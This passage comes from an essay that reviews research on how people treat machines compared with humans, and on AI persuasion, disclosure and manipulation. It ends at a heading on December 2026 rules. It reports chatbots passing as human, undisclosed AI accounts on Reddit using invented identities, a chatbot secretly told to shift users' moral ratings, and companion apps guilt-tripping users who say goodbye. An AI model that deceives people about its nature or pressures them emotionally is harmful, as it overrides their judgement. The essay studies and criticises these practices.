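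Suppose people give a human partner $4.00 on average and a machine $2.70, and the standard deviation is $2. The gap is −1.30 / 2, or −0.65, before the small correction. The minus sign means the machine got less.

If the amounts in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, *g* also gives the chance that a random person with a human partner is more generous than a random person with a machine partner:

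chance = Φ(0.65 / √2) = Φ(0.46) = 68%,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The √2 is there because the difference between two random people varies more than either person's own score. So a *g* of −0.65 is a substantial difference, but in about one pair in three the person with the machine would still be the more generous.

### Less generosity, similar trust

| Response | *g* (95% confidence interval) | Studies | Chance that a person with a human partner scores higher |
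|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 (−0.82 to −0.48) | 9 | 68% |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.27) | 8 | 60% |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.01) | 13 | 52% |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) | 18 | 51% |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 (−0.16 to 0.21) | 9 | 49% |

Prosocial behaviour means voluntary acts that benefit the partner, such as sharing money in a dictator game. Moral engagement covers moral acts and intentions, and feelings such as guilt. Behavioural trust means taking a risk on the partner or relying on it when the outcome is uncertain.

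On average, people rely on a machine about as readily as on a person but do less for it. Karpus and colleagues found a similar pattern among Americans, who expected an AI to cooperate but exploited it anyway. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value machines as much as humans for their usefulness, but less in their own right.

That may be too strong a reading of the generosity result. Part of the −0.65 probably comes from people assuming that nobody loses when they keep money instead of giving it to a machine, and matching the partners' performance doesn't control for that assumption. The assumption is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the category also includes behaviour to which it doesn't apply, such as adapting less to a machine's point of view in a joint task.

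Journals also tend to publish striking results more readily, which can inflate an average. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this, but they tested for it only where they had at least ten studies, which left out prosocial behaviour and moral engagement. They also did not search for unpublished work. But the studies in these two categories agreed closely, and for moral engagement the results varied no more than chance alone would produce.

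The results of the trust studies were less consistent. About 61% of the variation between them reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average of nearly zero combines settings where people trusted machines less with settings where they trusted them more.

People also rated machines lower on agency (by 0.71), responsibility (0.51), competence (0.46) and likeability (0.35). They rated machines as less competent even though the researchers had matched the partners' performance, so participants seem to have marked the machine down for something else.

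### Why strategic play shows so small a gap

Much of the apparent conflict between the pooled effect of −0.09 for strategic economic behaviour and the machine penalty in one-shot games comes from the difference in scale. When about half of people say yes in a yes-or-no choice, the standard deviation is about 0.5. The 7-percentage-point drop in cooperation for British participants when ChatGPT played the prisoner's dilemma is therefore about 0.14 standard deviations, which is inside the pooled interval. In the same game, the American gap was about 0.27 and the Japanese gap was close to zero. Gaps like these would average out to a small penalty, which is roughly what Zhou and colleagues found.

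The gap among American second movers in the trust game was much larger, at about 0.9 on this scale. But their choice was closer to a gift than to a strategic decision, so this gap resembles the prosocial results more than the strategic ones.

How the reviewers sorted the outcomes therefore matters a great deal. They put sharing in dictator games, the purest tests of generosity, under prosocial behaviour. That leaves strategic behaviour, which covers choices in which players anticipate and react to each other, with the games in which self-interest also limits how badly people treat a partner.

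The ultimatum game can hide how little a player cares about being fair to a machine, because the machine can refuse a low offer. Suppose a player would give a person 5 units out of 10 to be fair, but doesn't care about being fair to a machine. In a dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, the player gives the machine nothing. In an ultimatum game, the same player offers the machine 4 if they think it will refuse anything less. The gap between what the person and the machine are offered is 5 units in the dictator game but only 1 in the ultimatum game, even though the player's attitude to the machine hasn't changed.

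Christoph March's review of 90 experiments with computer players, *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), supports this explanation. March concluded that people play more selfishly and more rationally against computers. Both tendencies favour defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt or a repeated game, selfish calculation can favour cooperation. In early experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more with programs that responded to their moves, for example by playing tit for tat, than with each other.

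Public goods games, where contributing always loses the giver money, show a much larger drop. In several experiments, computer players repeated contributions that earlier participants had made. People gave about half as much in these groups as in human ones. The researchers attributed the remaining half to confusion, reasoning that nobody benefits from giving to a computer. March points out that some participants may have wanted to leave more money for the experimenter.

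People's weaker emotional response to machines may also reduce the average gap between how they treat machines and humans in strategic games. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022) found this weaker response across 138 experiments, and it applies to bad behaviour as well as good. In one experiment the paper describes, people who had delegated a task to an algorithm felt less pleasure when it succeeded and less anger when it failed. In another, people found coercion by a computer less unjust than coercion by a person and retaliated less. People may therefore show a machine somewhat less kindness than they would a human, but also punish it somewhat less. They are not always more lenient with machines, however. In the ultimatum game, British players demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person.

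A modest penalty in most of the games is a simpler explanation for the result in the strategic category than large effects in opposite directions that cancelled out. Large opposing effects are unlikely because the 13 studies would then have disagreed sharply. Only about a third of the variation between them reflected real differences, though 13 studies are too few to rule out some cancelling.

Zhou and colleagues also report a Bayesian analysis in which the strategic results were about four times as likely under "no difference" as under the alternative. The alternative assumed a 50% chance of a gap larger than 0.7 in either direction. Compared with that, a true gap of 0.1 would also look like no difference, so the analysis is evidence against a large penalty but not a small one.

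### Imagined and real partners

In some of the pooled studies, participants read a short description of, for example, a robot or a human employee and only imagined the encounter. Zhou and colleagues compared these studies with those in which participants interacted with a partner in real time.

| What participants rated | Imagined partner | Real-time partner |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport, empathy and similar qualities | −0.71 (5 studies) | 0.08 (12 studies) |
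| Responsibility for what happened | −0.63 (9 studies) | −0.19 (3 studies) |

Machines were at a disadvantage in rapport and empathy only when people imagined the interaction. Someone who reads the word "robot" has little to go on except their general idea of robots, while someone in a conversation can judge what the partner does. People who imagined lying to the Zurich experimenters similarly overestimated how much a recording would increase cheating.

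The evidence on responsibility is weaker. There are only three real-time studies, and their interval, −0.59 to 0.21, includes a gap almost as large as the one in studies of imagined interactions. The imagined-interaction studies in that comparison were all online and the real-time studies were all in a laboratory, so the setting could explain the difference.

Consumer research has found similar results. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The effects were smaller in experiments that were closer to real life. Companies and regulators that rely on surveys about imaginary chatbots may therefore overestimate how much people will dislike real ones.

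This finding can't be extended to generosity or guilt. Zhou and colleagues did not make the comparison for prosocial behaviour or moral engagement, because the results in each varied too little to need explaining. In other experiments with real money, people kept more for themselves when the partner was a machine, so at least some of the gap in generosity exists outside imagined scenarios.

The partner's appearance mattered too. People liked machines less than humans when the two looked different (−0.54), but almost as much when they looked the same (−0.06). Matching appearances also reduced the competence gap from 0.61 to 0.17, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance. The studies with matching appearances come closest to testing belief alone, and they suggest that much of the apparent dislike of machines is a reaction to how they look.

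In competitive or hostile encounters, people were more satisfied with a machine partner than with a human one, by 0.49 standard deviations across six studies. There was no clear difference in cooperative encounters. If people react less emotionally to machines, losing an argument to one may upset them less.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether participants' age, sex and country affected some of the ratings, and found no reliable difference in any of them. They did not run these tests on generosity, guilt or strategic play, so the result does not contradict the contrast between Japan and the United States. Few of their studies came from outside the West, and most of those were from East Asia.

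### When people prefer a machine's judgement

People can treat a machine less generously and still want its help. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues pooled 442 results on people's preferences from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they both think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the task to be tailored to an individual.

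To test this, coders rated each context on both conditions, according to MIT Sloan. Both hold, for example, when forecasting a product's sales or working out when an artist painted a picture. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations in such contexts and preferred humans by 0.50 in the others.

People preferred a human if the task was personal or if AI seemed less capable. After removing eight outliers, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports a preference for humans of 0.43 where the task was personal but AI seemed more capable, and 0.47 where the task was impersonal but AI seemed less capable. The first result fits people's tendency to choose a human for support even though they rate AI's replies more highly, since comfort after a death is very personal.

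The two conditions are a rough guide. Where both hold, the reviewers' figures imply that a new study's effect would most likely fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies would still find a preference for humans. The coders may also have judged what AI does better differently from the participants, some of whom took part more than twenty years ago.

Chugunova and Sele instead give the rule of thumb that people accept machines for analytical tasks but resist them for social or moral ones. Qin and colleagues tested a version of this by having 13 coders rate how analytical and how emotional each of 93 contexts was. These ratings did not predict when people would prefer AI. People may want individual attention even when a task requires logical reasoning, as when a doctor chooses a treatment.

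Chugunova and Sele add that people's reactions depend on how much authority the machine has. People often take an algorithm's advice, sometimes too readily, but dislike handing it the whole decision. When they only take its advice, they can still overrule it next time.

People can have these preferences without caring about the machine. A person may choose a program's sales forecast over an expert's and still keep all the money in a dictator game with that program.

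### Machines from before the chatbots

The main limitation of all these averages is that the studies behind them are old. Zhou and colleagues searched in February 2024, and none of the studies of generative AI that they found met their criteria. The most recent articles that Qin and colleagues pooled are from 2022. Most of the machines in the matched comparisons followed fixed rules, used older forms of machine learning or had a hidden human operator, and most participants met them only once.

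Results from newer experiments are mixed. The British players treated ChatGPT worse than a person in all five games, but *Playing Against the Machine* found no penalty once people could talk to GPT-5.2. Adding such studies to the pool could move the averages either way, depending on how many allow conversation.

Older studies in which a person secretly operated the "machine" are more useful than their age suggests, because participants talked with what seemed to be a fluent machine years before one existed. In eight such studies, people saw no less rapport or empathy in the supposed machine than in a human partner. But those participants had never used a real chatbot every day for work or company, and the pooled studies cannot show how that experience changes what people think they owe a machine.

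## Persuasion and manipulation by disclosed and hidden machines

If people treat a partner differently because they believe it is a machine, whoever controls that belief can exploit the difference. A company can let its software pass as a person and win cooperation or sales that customers would have refused a machine. It can disclose that an AI is speaking and benefit because people assume an AI has no reason to mislead them. Or it can attach an honest label that people notice and believe without finding the message any less convincing.

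### What counts as manipulation

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as changing someone's belief, position or opinion on a particular matter. That covers both a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking and a fraudster who talks a pensioner out of their savings. Manipulation is a narrower term that means bypassing a person's judgement, either by deceiving them about something that matters to their decision or by exploiting a feeling or habit to get them to do what they had decided against.

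A message can be very effective without being manipulative. One test for manipulation is whether the message would still work if people knew who was behind it, what that person wanted and how they were trying to get it. Sound evidence would still work, but a false identity usually wouldn't, because it helps only while people believe it. The test is worse at catching emotional pressure, since someone can know that a friend is sulking to make them stay, and stay anyway. In such cases it is better to ask whether the friend has given a reason to stay or has only made leaving unpleasant.

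### Passing as human

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell them apart. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. They analysed 1,023 games, each lasting up to five minutes.

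Some of the LLMs had only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and rarely writes more than a few words.

| Machine | Persona | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
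| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and so more often than they chose the actual human. The persona doubled the model's success rate. Someone who wants a machine to pass as a person may therefore need little more than a page of instructions.

The interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it, whereas people who get a message from a stranger online have no such warning. Interrogators who knew a lot about LLMs or often used chatbots were not consistently better at identifying the machine. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this, and in 61% of games they made small talk.

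Later experiments suggest that machines often pass as human, but not always. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, introduced GPT-4o to some participants as an "expert". Afterwards, 45% of these people described it in ways that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did more to make Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 seem human. They gave it a backstory, delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. Still, 87 people, roughly a third of those told they were talking to a human, doubted it. Some may have distrusted the story rather than the chatbot's writing.

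### Sales calls with and without disclosure

Passing as human can be profitable. The repeated games showed a trade-off between transparency and efficiency, because bots lost cooperation when people knew they were bots. A field experiment found a much larger loss in sales when customers knew the caller was a chatbot. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The calls followed a tight script, so the chatbot had few chances to make mistakes.

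An undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers beforehand that they would be talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Together, these results suggest that a disclosed chatbot sold about as much as an inexperienced worker.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and had shorter calls. They also thought the chatbot knew less and had less empathy, although customers who didn't know it was a machine were talking to the same chatbot. The negative effect of disclosure was smaller among customers with experience of AI, so it may well have shrunk since 2019.

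The researchers also varied when the financial services company's customers learned that they were dealing with a chatbot. Some learned at the start, some after the conversation, some after buying and some not at all, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a release from the journal's publisher. Luo and colleagues recommend late disclosure to reduce the loss of sales. They see customers' reaction as a prejudice against a competent machine, and argue that chatbots can save customers money because they are cheap to run. On that view, early disclosure leads people to turn down a good offer because of that prejudice.

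But customers who find out after buying decided under a false belief, and the fall in sales shows how much that belief mattered to many of them. They may have had reasons the researchers would not share, such as wanting someone to hold responsible if the product turned out badly. Late disclosure keeps the sale by withholding the information until customers can no longer use it, so it is manipulation even if the product is good.

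The effect of disclosure varies widely between settings. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a field experiment in which a truck-sharing platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers with offers of work. Disclosing that it was a chatbot reduced the chance of a response by only about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words, such as "um" and "well", made drivers more responsive, even after disclosure. A driver already knows the platform and can judge an offer from the route and the price, whereas someone buying a financial product has to rely more on the seller. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and responding to the chatbot commits a driver to much less than a purchase commits a buyer.

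### The hidden accounts on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it (*How Far Did They Go?*, 2026). To change users' opinions, the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, tailored to each user's sex, age, ethnicity and politics as inferred from earlier posts.

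Some accounts also used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists among them a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in late April.

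Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the researchers' accounts and made formal legal demands. The researchers' draft paper disappeared from the internet. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

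PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeated the draft's main result, that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This is weak evidence about how believing a commenter is human affects persuasion. The draft was never published, and the experiment had no accounts openly labelled as AI, so it cannot separate the effect of hiding the machine from the effect of what it wrote.

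The ethical objection does not depend on the size of the effect. When commenters say they survived an assault to support a conclusion, their experience is part of the evidence. Readers cannot check it, so they must either trust the person or ignore the point. An honest label would have shown that the experience never happened. Inventing a survivor was therefore manipulative, even if the rest of the comment was true.

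Hiding that an account is a bot can, on its own, be a milder wrong. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes automated accounts that gave awards to Reddit users. Some accounts were declared as bots and others posed as humans, but all followed the same procedure. These researchers did not ask for consent either, and they acknowledge a "mild form of deception". But a user who received an award from a supposed fan had not revealed anything private or changed their political views because of a false story.

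### Trusting a machine that seems to want nothing

People's beliefs about a machine can help it persuade them even when they know it is a machine. In Lu, Tormala and Duhachek's *Receptive to AI* (2025), about 2,100 people across four studies read arguments against their own views on topics such as universal healthcare, vaccination and gun control. Everyone in a study read the same message, but some thought it came from an AI and others from a person or group.

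People rated the AI as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them. The gap in perceived intent to persuade was larger for a human expert (6.54 against 5.26 for ChatGPT) than for another participant (5.59 against 5.17). People were also more willing to consider and share opposing arguments from an AI than from a social media influencer or an advocacy group.

Influencers and advocacy groups obviously want to persuade people, so these comparisons may show distrust of campaigners more than trust in machines. The expert is a fairer comparison on knowledge, but an expert who argues for a policy in public also has a position to defend. The researchers describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary.

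DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how much an AI's influence depends on seeming neutral. They had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the other party.

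The strongest warning reduced the AI's influence by 28%. Agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points without a warning. People who read the strongest warning wrote and argued more, so they were not simply ignoring the AI.

Perceived neutrality therefore seems to add to an AI's influence, though most of that influence remains without it. The 28% figure is only a rough estimate of how much neutrality contributes. It may be too low because some participants probably did not believe the warning, or too high because others may have become hostile when the warning reminded them of the opposing party.

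A machine with no wishes of its own can still be dangerous, because it can be used by someone who has them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) prints the instructions its researchers gave a chatbot, which were to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" while pushing people's rating of an immoral act up if it was low and down if it was high, without saying so. An "AI" label would have been accurate, but it would not have told people what they most needed to know, which was that the chatbot was trying to change their ratings. People are also more candid with machines, which adds to the risk because whoever runs the chatbot may learn what a user is ashamed of.

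### Labels that leave the message intact

Many proposals to limit AI propaganda rely on labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label makes a political message less persuasive. GPT-4o wrote one message in favour of each of four policies, including letting colleges pay student athletes and allowing geoengineering research. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, which was credited to an expert AI model, credited to a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

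Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger), and 0.11 points larger than with no label. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so few could have overlooked it.

The experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one. A loss of 2.89 points would be about 30% of the message's influence. Among participants who believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and was close to significant. Older people responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one. But the comparison with unlabelled text is more relevant to a labelling law, because most human writing online carries no label. The largest loss in the interval for that comparison is 1.73 points, or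 18%.

Boissin and colleagues found a similar result in conversation. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a human-like style. In the final sample of 955 people, confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between people told their partner was an AI and those told it was an expert.

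A Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by more than 500,000 to one over a model that included the label, writing style and several combinations of factors, so the figure does not measure the evidence about the label alone. Because the researchers never said that the expert was a person, some participants in that group knew or guessed that they were talking to a machine. The result did not change when the researchers excluded people who had said so.

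Ballot and colleagues found the opposite with 554 people in Britain and the United States who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. The participants debated a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude over three rounds. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they thought they were talking to an AI and by 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted that confidence would fall more when people thought they were talking to an AI.

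Part of this gap may come from leaving out the 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The researchers removed doubters from one group only, leaving about 180 people in it, and doubters may be harder to persuade in general. The gap would have been about 4 points instead of 6 if the excluded 87 had changed their minds as much as people in the AI group did, and less than 2 if they had not changed their minds at all.

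The topic may explain some of the remaining difference. A theory about a vaccine affects people's own decisions, unlike one about the Kennedy assassination, and Ballot and colleagues suggest that this makes people look harder at who is speaking. They also think that people have grown warier of chatbots. Their participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues found with earlier chatbots. Trust in a machine's neutrality may therefore be temporary, or may depend on whether people compare the machine with a lobbyist or a student.

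### Judging a partner and judging an argument

Even taken at face value, Ballot's result means the AI label removed a little over two fifths of the message's effect, compared with four fifths of sales in the telephone experiment. In the other two experiments, the label removed little or none of the effect. The results probably differ because people were judging different things.

Someone who reads an argument for importing cheaper medicines can judge whether the reasons are good. The reasons are the same whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a sensible reader may give little weight to a label saying which it was. A customer on the telephone is deciding whether to rely on the caller, so what the caller knows and cares about is relevant. In the games for money, players were deciding how to treat their partner, so the partner's identity was almost all that mattered.

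Other evidence fits this account. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments in which participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, so a label cannot explain the AI's advantage. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) reviews three studies by Ji and Zhang in which people found AI's corrections of health misinformation more logical than human ones but considered AI a less credible source. Labeling the corrections "AI-written" made them less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect.

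The distinction is not absolute, because readers take many of the facts in an argument on trust. Most people can't check a claim about vaccine trials during a three-round chat, so they judge it by whether the speaker seems fair. In Ballot's experiment, people who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. But they rated its neutrality after the debate, so some may have rated it as neutral because it had convinced them.

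The gap between sales and arguments may also have simpler explanations. Participants in the label experiments were paid to read to the end, whereas customers can hang up before hearing the best part of the pitch. Luo and colleagues found that hang-ups did not account for their result, but calls were still shorter when the bot was disclosed. Moving a slider from 50 to 60 is also free, while buying a financial product costs money. A better test would have the same chatbot sell the same product under both labels, once with figures that customers could check and once with only its own recommendation. If the label matters because customers have to trust the seller, it should reduce sales much less when they can check the figures.

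### Companion apps that press users to stay

Companion apps can pressure users even when those users know they are talking to a machine. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users say goodbye. On each of six apps, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving.

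On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. About a third of these were lines such as "You're leaving already?", which could be read as ordinary politeness. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 25%. The rest included claims that leaving would hurt the companion, and role-play in which the companion physically held the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, produced no replies classed as manipulative.

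To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral line or one of five manipulative ones. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
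|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer. The promise of one more thing made them curious, and the other lines made some of them angry enough to answer back, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." This looks like the mindless social habit that Nass and Moon described, which here benefits the app maker.

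Hinting that there was more to say kept people chatting longest and did not make them want to quit the app. Companies that measure only complaints and cancellations would therefore have no reason to remove it. The tactic worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat, so it does not depend on a long attachment.

A minute and a half is little time to lose, and a human friend can also be hard to get away from. The experiments had no human partner, so they do not show whether people find it easier to leave a machine. The audit also does not show that the companies wrote or wanted these lines, since users create many of the characters on some of the apps, and an LLM playing a jealous lover may produce such replies unprompted. But the companies earn more when people stay, and Flourish's record shows that a companion app can let its users leave freely.

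These replies meet the definition of manipulation because they press the user to reverse a decision they have just announced and offer no real reason for doing so. Some are also deceptive. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) rank designs by how much humanity a machine claims. A humanlike assistant that reminds users it is only a machine ranks near the bottom, and one that claims emotions and a lasting self ranks at the top. They would allow the top level only in rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide.

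"I exist solely for you" belongs at the top of that scale even when the app displays an AI label beside it. Users can see from the label that Jessie is a machine, but its makers can still lead them to believe that it needs them, when the makers have no good evidence that it does.

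## Disclosure rules when people cannot tell who is human

A companion app can mislead people about what it needs even when it is labeled as AI. Without a label, people also have to guess whether they are dealing with a machine, and they guess badly. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings, and judged which ones AI had written. In the three main experiments they were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Paying them for right answers or telling them after each profile whether they had been right made little difference.

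### Suspicion falls on people too

Participants agreed with each other more often than chance would explain, so they were using some of the same clues, many of them wrong. They were 5% more likely to suspect AI when a profile contained grammatical mistakes, although such profiles were 15% less likely to come from AI. They took the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but neither was reliable. Repetition was a good clue, but they gave it too little weight. A simple rule based on whether other readers had found a profile repetitive or nonsensical would have been right 58.8% of the time. LLMs write much more fluently now, so even those clues are probably less useful.

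Jakesch and colleagues then selected AI-written profiles with the features people associate with human writing. Readers judged these to be human-written 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people.

When readers are this bad at spotting AI, most of the writers they suspect may be human. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 profiles, and a reader correctly identifies 52% of each kind. The reader would suspect 104 of the AI profiles and 384 of the 800 human ones. Nearly four in five of the suspected writers would be people, and a suspected profile would have a 21% chance of being AI-written, compared with 20% for a profile picked at random.

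Trust between people drops when one suspects that AI was involved. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) calls this the "replicant effect" and cites evidence of it in chats, online dating and email. The effect seems to depend on comparison. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on Airbnb host profiles. When every profile had an AI label, people trusted the hosts about as much as when every profile had a human label. When the labels were mixed, people trusted the hosts with AI labels significantly less.

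If that result holds more widely, the penalty for using AI would fade once everyone was known to use it. At present, though, people face a mixture of human and AI writing. A host's profile is also partly an advertisement, so readers may react differently to a message from a friend.

Labelling some AI content also changes what readers should think about the rest. Suppose the writers of 150 of those 200 AI profiles now label them. Only 50 of the 850 unlabelled profiles are then by AI, or 6%, compared with 20% before. A sensible reader will trust an unlabelled profile more, so the more writers comply, the more the others gain by not labelling theirs. This is only arithmetic, and it assumes that readers know roughly how many writers comply, but it suggests that a widely obeyed labelling rule needs stronger enforcement than a widely ignored one.

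### The price of admitting it and the price of being caught

People who disclose that they used AI in their work also lose others' trust, according to *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less. Even frequent AI users reacted this way.

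Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to people seeing AI use as less legitimate. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss. This may not conflict with the Airbnb result, where the penalty disappeared once every host had the same label, because telling people that disclosure is compulsory does not show them that everyone else uses AI too.

Part of the penalty may come from people overestimating how much AI did. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, in which people were sceptical of headlines with an AI label, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. More detailed disclosures might correct that assumption. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) varied how much detail readers got about AI use in news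 articles and found that some disclosures lowered trust and others did not.

Hiding the use of AI is riskier, because people may find out. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In the scenario, they fell ill some months later, and the insurer paid less than they had hoped. They then learned whether it had actually used AI to calculate their coverage. Participants gave all ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

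| What the insurer said and did | Sense of betrayal | Attitude to the insurer | Likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it did not use AI, and did not | 4.37 | 3.39 | 3.06 |
| Said it used AI, and did | 5.06 | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Said it used AI, but did not | 5.20 | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Said it did not use AI, but did | 5.51 | 2.12 | 1.95 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla emphasise the large gap between the first row and the last. But an insurer that already uses AI is choosing between the second row and the last, where the gap is much smaller. Lying about AI raised feelings of betrayal by 0.45 points and lowered attitudes to the company by 0.37 points. With about 100 people in each group, both differences are larger than chance would usually produce, but the 0.09-point difference in willingness to renew is not. Most of the damage followed from using AI at all, at least in a story where the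 customer is ill and short of money. The experiment did not include a story in which the insurer's AI had paid out generously.

These figures also show how strong the incentive to hide can be. Let *D* be what a company loses by disclosing, *L* what it loses if customers discover the truth, and *q* the chance that they do. Hiding pays on average if

*q* × *L* < *D*, which means that *q* < *D* / *L*.

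If customers who never find out feel as they would about a company that doesn't use AI, then on the attitude ratings *D* is 3.39 − 2.49 = 0.90 and *L* is 3.39 − 2.12 = 1.27. Hiding AI use then gives a higher expected rating than disclosing it, unless the chance of discovery is above 71%. On the renewal ratings, the threshold is 92%.

A real scandal would bring newspaper stories and lawsuits, unlike an imagined one, so the true thresholds are probably lower. But people identify AI text with close to chance accuracy, so a company that conceals a good chatbot may face little risk of discovery. If the risk is one in ten, discovery has to do more than ten times as much damage as disclosure before the company is better off being honest. In the experiment, it did 1.4 times as much. Schilke and Reimann's work, as a University of Arizona article explains, also suggests that exposure erodes trust more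 than disclosure does, but it does not suggest a tenfold difference. A law has to make up the difference through fines or a better chance of catching companies that conceal their chatbots.

### The rules in December 2026

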